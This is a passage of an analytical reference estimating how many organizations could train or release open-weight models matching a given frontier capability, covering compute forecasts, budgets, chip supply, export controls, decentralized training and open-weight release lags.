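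Training costs are falling for an outside developer that only needs to match last year's model, though headlines about rising costs can obscure this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, because the leading developers increase their compute fivefold each year and cheaper chips offset only part of that increase.

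## Estimating how many organizations could train one

By the estimate above, a comparable model that takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $23 million to develop, and less than half that a year later if the compute needed falls tenfold. One way to estimate how many organizations could develop such a model is to count past large training runs and identify who carried them out. Another is to use the distribution of budgets across organizations to estimate how many more could afford one as the cost falls.

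### Counting large training runs

The best-known list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers search recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, then estimate each model's training compute. If the developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training text, they can calculate compute by simple multiplication. If not, they often infer it from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this second method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The mid-2025 version lists 33 models, plus a separate group of 22 that are probably below the threshold but might exceed it.

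Two forecasts extend such counts into the future. Both use Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, meaning models that are widely cited or used, expensive, record-setting or historically important.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of the largest training run from the money invested in its chips, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then assumes that the annual number of notable models grows 18% a year, and distributes their compute below that of the largest run, roughly following the 2010 to 2024 pattern of a few models near the top and many far below. Finally, it counts the models above a given threshold.

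Kumar and Manning start instead from the total compute available for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. They reserve 40% of it for training released models (30% from 2027) and assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of that share. They divide the rest among smaller runs following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when runs ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. Their model then samples runs of each size until they use up the compute allocated to that size.

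| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals. Epoch AI's range runs from a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after the clusters now under construction, to an aggressive one with a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

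The forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, but for the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. This gap isn't surprising, because the results depend heavily on how compute is spread across models, and that pattern has varied. Epoch AI found that using a different year's pattern could change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data that included those years.

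For the middle of 2025, Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 34 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the number on the list. This is only a weak test, since Epoch AI had already found about 30 when Kumar and Manning published that April. The counts for 2026 are harder to check because data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months, which fits the forecast of 32 new ones for the year.

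The forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP look less reliable. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3 in February 2025, it would have been about ten times that size. Companies may have larger undisclosed runs. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies no longer saw sufficient returns from ever larger pre-training runs. The disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 reinforced those reports, though the article argues that the race to scale up isn't over.

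### From models to developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection made two each, and ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the ratio stays at 2.75 models per developer, Kumar and Manning's medians of 77 models by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028 would come from 28 and 60 developers. Both developer counts are probably too high, because the model totals are cumulative and established companies add to them every few months. Some developers also drop out. Inflection stopped competing in 2024, after Microsoft hired most of its staff, but its two models remain on the list.

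The example in this reference needs a lower threshold because its comparable model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, estimates that 50 to 100 existing models exceeded that level in mid-2025. At 2.75 models per developer, these would come from 18 to 36 developers. A run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls between the two thresholds, so perhaps 15 to 20 developers had completed a run that large by then.

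Twenty is a reasonable rough estimate of how many organizations could train such a model in September 2025, when DeepSeek released the one on which the example is based. A few rich organizations that could have trained one had surely never tried. Others would have needed much less compute because they could start from somebody else's open-weight model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model, since R1 is V3 with further training, and a company that further trained a downloaded model wouldn't appear in the count.

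### Why a fixed threshold misses most newcomers

Both forecasts count models above a fixed compute threshold, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI left algorithmic improvements out of its forecast because it found little evidence on how they affect investment.

Suppose a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach in mid-2023. At a catch-up rate of 3× a year, it would have taken about 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and at 10× a year, 10²³ FLOP.

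| Threshold | Models above it in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 |
| 10²³ FLOP | at least 324 |

Someone tracking only the original threshold would therefore have counted 33 sufficiently large training runs, when there were at least 324. Not all of those models had the capability, since many predate the better methods or were built for narrower purposes. But their developers had shown that they could carry out a run that large, and some of them could have reached the capability by doing another with current methods.

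Another reason the forecasts undercount smaller runs is that the database covers the largest models well but misses many smaller ones. Only 156 of the 324 models met Epoch AI's definition of notable, and only 84 of those had a usable compute estimate. Models far below the frontier seldom set a record or attract a thousand citations, but they matter most when counting the developers who can reach a fixed capability after its cost has fallen for a few years.

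Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model that completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, shows that training compute can be a poor predictor of capability. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used, so *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) assumes 35 trillion tokens and estimates the training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, yet many commentators regard K3 as a frontier-class model.

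### The spread of budgets

The second method works with money. Let N(B) be the number of organizations able to spend more than B on a model, and suppose that

N(B) = c / Bᵃ,

where c is a constant and a is the rate at which the number of organizations rises as the required budget falls. If a is 1, ten times as many organizations can spend $1 million as can spend $10 million. If a is 0.5, about three times as many can. The invented numbers in the opening section, where 3, 12 and then 50 organizations could afford a capability, correspond to an a of about 0.6.

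If the cost of a comparable model is C this year and C / d next year, the number of organizations able to pay becomes

N(C / d) = c × dᵃ / Cᵃ = dᵃ × N(C).

The number of organizations able to train one therefore grows by a factor of dᵃ a year. A catch-up rate of 10× and the recent 49% yearly gain in chip price-performance give a d of about 15. The number then grows 3.9-fold a year if a = 0.5, and 15-fold if a = 1.

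That calculation covers only the final training run. The full cost falls more slowly, to $9.5 million after one year and $8.0 million after three in the earlier estimate. The table illustrates what both assumptions imply if 20 organizations can afford the model at the start, and is not a forecast.

| Years since release | Final run only, a = 0.5 | Final run only, a = 1 | Full cost, a = 0.5 | Full cost, a = 1 |
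|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 77 | 300 | 31 | 49 |
| 2 | 300 | 4,500 | 34 | 57 |
| 3 | 1,160 | 67,500 | 34 | 59 |

The estimates in the second column soon become implausibly high, because fewer than 67,500 organizations have any interest in training a language model. The estimates in the two columns on the right are too low, because they keep the earlier estimate's $8 million floor, which is probably too high, and hold every organization's budget constant. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above a fixed compute threshold will grow 1.4- to 1.7-fold a year without any improvement in methods, which suggests how much budgets matter.

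Nobody seems to have measured the exponent *a* for the budgets of organizations that might train a model. The closest evidence is on the sizes of training runs. The mid-2025 count of runs above a size threshold rises from 33 to about 324 as the threshold falls a hundredfold, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.5.

Kumar and Manning's data suggest a lower value of a. In their notation, runs ten times larger receive 10ᵏ times as much compute in total. Each of those runs uses ten times as much compute, so there are 10ᵏ⁻¹ times as many of them. Well below the frontier, this is equivalent to a = 1 − k. Their historical values of k lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so a is close to zero, and each tenfold fall in the threshold adds roughly the same number of models instead of multiplying the total. Their data leave out many small models, so they also tried k from 0.5 to 0.9, which corresponds to a from 0.1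 to 0.5.

Training runs are an imperfect guide to budgets because most organizations that could afford one choose not to do it. Company sizes in many countries also roughly follow a power law, with an exponent near 1, so as costs fall, the number of organizations that could pay may rise faster than the number of runs. Almost everything researchers know about AI budgets concerns the largest spenders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, so $23 million is about five hours of its spending. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they too can easily afford a comparable model. It is unclear how many startups, universities, public programs and ordinary companies could find between $5 million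 and $50 million, because there is no census of them.

The best-supported value of a is 0.5. At that value, the number of organizations able to train a comparable model would grow 1.6-fold in the first year if the estimate uses the full cost, or 3.9-fold if it uses only the cost of the final run. That would raise the number from 20 in September 2025 to roughly 30 to 80 a year later.

### Whether chips are available

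Developers with enough money to train a model still need someone to sell or rent them the chips, and a few companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the total to Google. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

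This concentration is a serious obstacle to training the world's largest model, but a much smaller one for a developer that needs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilization, that takes 2.8 million H100-hours, or about 1,300 H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to around 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of that capacity. The rest would be enough for about 6,000 such runs at once, although most of those chips are used for other work and rentals were scarce early in 2026.

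The leading developers' share of compute may rise. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples, which takes their share to about 80% within five years. But the total would have grown 243-fold by then, so everybody else would still have about 60 times as much compute as at the start. Even this degree of concentration wouldn't stop outside developers from reaching a fixed capability.

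Concentrated chip ownership could make it easier to stop newcomers by refusing to rent to them. All of the big five except Meta rent out chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. If a handful of cloud companies refused to serve certain newcomers, by agreement or under government order, those newcomers might be unable to rent a large cluster even if they had enough money. But smaller providers own the remaining chips, and 1,300 H100s is not a large cluster by current standards.

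Some organizations don't need to pay for compute. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the compute was a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each. At the B300 price used earlier, renting that many chips for three months would cost more than $8 million.

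Governments also provide computing infrastructure that developers can use for training. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared European public infrastructure. People had considered this unfeasible because of the slower connections between machines. A count of organizations with $23 million to spend would miss this project.

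### Export controls and Chinese chips

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls affect DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, Chinese companies that are among the developers most relevant to a coverage estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024.

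China's domestic production of AI chips is far behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even if Huawei meets its own targets.

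On paper, Huawei's chip output for 2026 could train more than 600 comparable models at once, each using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, but at 30% utilization the Huawei center could complete one of these training runs in about two days.

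Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, has already trained a larger model, LongCat 2.0, on domestic chips. It says it used more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that training took about 10²⁵ FLOP and roughly 33 days, based on an average of 48 billion active parameters per token and more than 35 trillion tokens of text. They find Meituan's account feasible and consistent, though the company hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often the chips failed. They also note that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

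Developers have good reasons for that preference. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which is closely related to the GB300. At those prices, the Huawei chips needed for the same training would cost four to five times as much.

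Such a penalty delays a developer's ability to reach a given capability. If the cost of compute for that capability falls 15-fold a year, a developer that pays five times as much for compute can afford the model about seven months later. If the cost falls only threefold a year, because catch-up is slow, the delay is about a year and a half. Export controls could therefore lengthen the coverage period somewhat if the most likely outside developers are Chinese and can't get Nvidia chips, but they can't extend it indefinitely.

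The controls may also loosen. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Exports on that scale would matter a great deal for competition at the frontier, but less for a developer that needs the equivalent of 1,300 H100s.

### Whether enough people know how

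A large training run can fail even when a developer has enough chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips constantly pass data to one another, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham add that the final run may use a fifth or less of a program's total compute, so a team needs dependable access to chips for many months to prepare for it.

Marin is a useful test of how much experience a team needs. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that its staff grew from one to ten in the year before the run. The team's largest earlier models took about 10²³ FLOP, and the new one took 27 times as much. To prepare, the team trained four much smaller versions, which took about 1% of the final compute. Huxiu reports that these showed abnormal gradients (the signals that adjust a model's parameters), so the team changed its method to keep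 the large run stable. The team also wrote its own software for dividing the model's experts among the chips, because it found no mature version. In September, Hall said the run was going "almost boringly well".

The team of ten was unusual in that its founder, Percy Liang, directs Stanford's center for research on large models, and outside volunteers also contribute. The plan also implies a utilization of under 20%, which is better than Arcee's 10% but half of what a well-run cluster achieves. Still, the examples of Arcee and Marin suggest that a few dozen capable engineers are enough, and an organization with $20 million can find that many without much difficulty.

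The expertise needed to train a model is probably falling as well. Marin publishes its code, data recipes, training curves and failed experiments during the run, and the tools that Simpson describes are free. A team that starts in 2027 can copy decisions that Marin had to work out for itself.

### Training across many small sites

In principle, a group could spread a training run over many small sites connected by the ordinary internet instead of using a large cluster. The difficulty is that in normal training, all the chips exchange their corrections to the model after every batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

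Researchers have found several ways to send less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, which cuts traffic 500-fold with a small loss in quality. That loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and by extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data center to get the same result. Sites can also round off their corrections or send only the largest ones. Another approach splits the model across computers, so that a home computer has to hold only a few layers.

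The largest such run completed so far appears to be Covenant 72B, from early 2026. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a smaller run that was open to anyone. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, joining and leaving as they liked.

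| Model | Training | Estimated compute | Compared with Covenant 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Over the internet | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/18 |
| Covenant 72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Data center | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 times |
| LongCat 2.0 | Data center | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 times |
| Kimi K3 | Data center | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 times |

At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, a run of Covenant's size could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp about 11 months after its release. At 2× a year, it would take about three years. Both estimates assume that the participants use the most efficient methods available and lose nothing by working over the internet. Covenant 72B didn't use the most efficient methods. It copied the design of Meta's Llama 3, and Import AI compares it to models from 2023 or 2024.

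Larger training runs over the internet seem feasible. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once gathered enough computing power to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much compute as Kimi K3 may have taken. Epoch AI doubts that internet training will catch up with the largest runs this decade, but it doesn't have to catch up to reach a fixed level of capability.

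For now, these projects use no more compute than a company could rent. Covenant's participants had about 160 chips between them, and a company that rented the same number in one place could have done the work in about six weeks. But these projects would be more difficult to prevent, because a cloud provider can turn away a customer who wants a thousand chips, while 20 groups with a single server each, perhaps in different countries, are much harder to notice.

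## Counting who has actually released comparable models

By the estimate above, about 20 organizations could have trained a comparable model in September 2025, and 30 to 80 could have done so a year later. Far fewer have published one. Releases provide a check on the earlier estimates. They are easier to count than budgets because each has a date, a developer and usually some test scores.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

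Closed models usually reach a new level of capability first. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up, using the ECI, its combined score for general capability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

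The estimated lag depends on how the researchers define "significantly." Because ECI scores are uncertain, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and when the researchers instead required the open model to have a higher central score, the average lag rose to six months.

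The gap in points also suggests the longer figure. The best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, the frontier gains 8 points in about seven months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best closed models. Only the first matters much for estimating coverage, because the coverage period starts with an open-weight release. In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months.

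Averages also hide large jumps in the lag. On July 15, 2026, the best open-weight model by central score in the September data was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 152.0, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost eight months earlier. The next day Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and the lag fell to a little over four months. By September 1 it had grown back to about six months, because no open-weight model in the data had beaten Kimi K3.

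Kimi K3 also shows why it matters who chooses the tests. Moonshot published the model's results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) found that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On the ECI, all three closed models score higher than Kimi K3, though Opus 4.8 leads by only 0.4 points.

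The lag for cyberattacks seems to be at the longer end of this range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest Cyber ECI of any open-weight model in October 2026, and closed models had reached the same score 6 to 7 months earlier. In the same month, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

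In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older on short tasks and seven months older on long simulated attacks. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The seven-month figure seems the better guide to serious misuse, because long simulated attacks are closer to what a real intruder has to do.

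### When the second, third and fifth developers arrived

The lag covers only the first open-weight release at each level. A coalition needs every developer to join, so how quickly the others follow matters more to it. The table gives the dates when developers reached ECI scores of 140 and 145. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model used in the running example, scores about 145.

The scores and dates come from Epoch AI's September data, and the open or closed status comes mainly from its earlier tables. Each organization counts once, at its first open-weight model whose central score reaches the level. Models under restrictive licenses count too, since someone misusing a model can ignore its license.

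| | ECI of 140 | ECI of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| First closed model | OpenAI, o1, December 17, 2024 | OpenAI, o3, April 16, 2025 |
| First open-weight developer | DeepSeek, R1 update, May 28, 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 Thinking, November 6, 2025 |
| Second | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2, July 12, 2025 | DeepSeek, V3.2, December 1, 2025 |
| Third | Alibaba, Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 25, 2025 | Z.ai, GLM-5, February 11, 2026 |
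| Fifth | Z.ai, GLM-4.6, September 30, 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 14, 2026 |
| Time from closed to first open | 5.3 months | 6.7 months |
| Time from first to fifth open | 4.1 months | 5.2 months |

The fourth developers were OpenAI, with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and MiniMax, with M2.5 in February 2026.

The date a developer reached a threshold can depend on a fraction of a point. DeepSeek's original R1 came out in January 2025, five weeks after o1, and scored 0.3 points below the 140 threshold. With a threshold of 139.5, the lag between closed and open models would have been five weeks instead of five months. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored a hundredth of a point below the 145 threshold. In Epoch AI's May data, it and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking were both just above 145, so the first three developers to reach it were Alibaba in July 2025, DeepSeek in September and Moonshot in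 November. A typical 90% interval for one of these models is four or five points wide, so the order in which developers reached a threshold isn't reliable.

The spacing between arrivals is somewhat more robust. In all of these versions, the second developer arrives within about three months of the first, and the fifth within four to eight months. The true spacing could be shorter, because several likely candidates, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2, have no score. Alibaba might also have reached 145 two months earlier than the table shows. Its hosted service Qwen 3.5 Plus, which runs a 397-billion-parameter model, scored 147.2 in February 2026, but Epoch AI's table doesn't list it as either open or closed.

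The higher levels show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 defined a score of 150 in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it more than eight months later, in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June and an update to DeepSeek's V4 Flash in July, so three developers reached that level in less than four months.

After the first five developers reached 140, others followed more slowly. MiniMax was sixth in February 2026, followed by Google in April and Nvidia in June. The total rose from five in September 2025 to at least eight a year later, a factor of 1.6. That matches the low end of the earlier forecast, in which the number of organizations able to train such a model grows 1.6- to 3.9-fold in a year. The counts are so small that they support the forecast only weakly, and they cover organizations that released a model rather than all those able to train one.

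### What the first arrivals spent

Falling costs probably had little to do with the first wave. Epoch AI estimates that the first five open-weight models to reach 140 took between 3.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the later ones took no less than the earlier ones. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the compute needed should have halved between the first model and the fifth.

These developers already had enough compute. DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024, and it scored 133. R1, which is V3 with further training to reason, scored almost 140 a month later. The method for training reasoning models presumably then spread from company to company in 2025. So developers with similar budgets can reach similar performance at almost the same time once they learn the method, without waiting for prices to fall.

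Alibaba's arrival at 145 looks more like an effect of falling costs. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Alibaba model of nearly the same size, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the newer model took about as much, it matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp six and a half months later with roughly a sixth of the compute.

The figure of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Alibaba's model is relevant to the unresolved forecast of how little compute a model at DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level would need by September 2026. With five months left, the figure is within both forecasters' intervals and above both of their central predictions. But Alibaba may have used more training text than before, and the model's score could be anywhere from 142 to 148.

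### Why modified versions don't count

The table includes only organizations that trained their own base model. Many organizations publish modified versions of someone else's. For example, Nous Research and Arcee AI released a fine-tuned Llama 3 in 2024, and DeepSeek has published versions of Alibaba's and Meta's models that it trained on R1's outputs. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, so these releases are very weak evidence of how many organizations could train a comparable model.

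Modified copies and new base models also affect a coalition differently. If the original model has no safeguard, the coverage period ended when its developer published it, and a modified copy changes nothing. If the original has a tamper-resistant safeguard and somebody publishes a copy without it, the safeguard has failed. That failure depends on the cost of removing the safeguard, while the arrival of a new base model depends on the cost of training one. Counting both as arrivals would mix up two ways the coalition can fail.

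Fine-tuning can push a model from slightly below the chosen level to above it. Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, a modified Llama 2 from July 2023, scored 116.8, against 113.6 for Meta's version, released two days earlier. The intervals around those scores overlap, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, a model without safeguards that scores two or three points below the chosen level should count as a near arrival, since other people may be able to close the gap cheaply.

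### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The next table lists the main developers that have recently published weights for base models they trained themselves, along with each developer's highest-scoring model known to be open.

| Developer | Type and country | Open-weight model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Startup, China | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 |
| DeepSeek | AI company owned by a hedge fund's founder, China | V4 Flash update, July 2026 | 154.4 |
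| Z.ai | Listed AI company, China | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.0 |
| MiniMax | Listed AI company, China | M2.5, February 2026 | 146.8 |
| Alibaba | Technology conglomerate, China | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026 | 145.0 |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker, United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 143.1 |
| Google | Technology conglomerate, United States | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 142.4 |
| OpenAI | AI company, United States | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 140.7 |
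| Xiaomi | Electronics maker, China | MiMo V2.5 Pro, April 2026 | – |
| Arcee AI | Startup, United States | Trinity Large, January 2026 | – |
| Mistral | AI company, France | Large 4, October 2026 | – |
| Thinking Machines | Startup, United States | Inkling 2 Mini, November 2026 | – |
| Amazon | Technology conglomerate, United States | Ergo, December 2026 | – |

The last five have no ECI score, but some are clearly strong. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged MiMo V2.5 Pro comparable to leading closed models at a lower price. It scored Inkling 2 Mini at 20 on its Intelligence Index, far below the leaders. Small newcomers like Arcee, with its $20 million budget, matter most for this question, but they are also the most likely to lack a score based on many public benchmarks.

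All five developers in the 145 column are Chinese, so a coalition of only American companies would have included none of them. Two July 2026 models from Thinking Machines scored 148.7 and 150.2, which might make it a sixth developer at that level if their weights are public. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. Because Chinese companies now publish the strongest open weights, that gap largely determines how soon a new capability becomes available to download.

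The American releases in the table score well below their developers' best models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher. Gemma 4 scored 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released six weeks earlier. At the frontier's recent pace, those gaps equal roughly eight and ten months of progress. Companies that would not publish their newest model will publish one equal to last year's, so the number of developers willing to release a model at a fixed level of capability grows over time, along with the number able to.

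The strongest open-weight models are also getting harder to run. Kimi K3, which scaling01 describes as by far the largest open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Hardly anyone can run it at home, but a group with money can rent the servers, and a smaller model usually matches its performance later.

### What developers report about safeguards

None of these developers is known to have released a comparable model with a safeguard that survived serious attempts to remove it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's finding that open models' safeguards are easy to bypass.

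OpenAI comes closest to having released a comparable model. Its model card for gpt-oss-120b describes filtering hazardous material, especially on biological threats, out of the pre-training data. Before release, OpenAI also fine-tuned the model for harmful uses and concluded that it still did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold in biology or cybersecurity. That test measured how dangerous the model could become, not how hard it is to undo a protection. The test would not justify releasing a model above the threshold.

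Google's model card for Gemma 3 describes filtering child sexual abuse material and some personal data from the training data, but neither filter would stop someone from getting the model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Alibaba labeled more than 30 trillion tokens of text for traits including safety, educational value and subject, according to its technical report on Qwen3. Labeling doesn't itself remove unsafe text, though it could be a first step toward filtering it.

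The Chinese startups mostly document tests of the finished model. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 covers attempts to draw out harmful answers with hostile prompts, and Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 gives results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Neither kind of test involves changing the weights. DeepSeek is the most direct about this problem, acknowledging in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in protections.

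These documents describe models from 2025, and MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, Xiaomi, Arcee, Thinking Machines and Amazon may have done more since. An estimator should check each developer's latest model card before placing that developer inside or outside a coalition. It is fairly clear, though, that DeepSeek was the first to publish weights at 140 and did so without a tamper-resistant safeguard, so the coverage period at that level was zero.

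### Developers that could publish and don't

Meta has trained a comparable model but has not released its weights. Its Llama models made it the best-known American publisher of open weights, but the strongest Llama 4 model in Epoch AI's data, from April 2025, scored only 133. A year later Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6, easily passing both levels in the arrival table. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark as available only through an API, meaning that customers send requests to Meta's servers, so Meta appears in neither column of the table.

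Alibaba has closed only some of its models. It offers Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.6 in May 2026, only through an API, as it has done with its Max models since January 2025. It still publishes smaller models, such as Qwen 3.8 27B in August. Its open models lag behind its closed ones, but they reach a given level of performance soon afterwards. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Max, the closed flagship from September 2025.

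Baidu published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 family in June 2025, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued publicly that closed models were better. Two months later, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Competition from DeepSeek and Alibaba probably influenced both decisions, which suggests that one company's release can make others more willing to follow.

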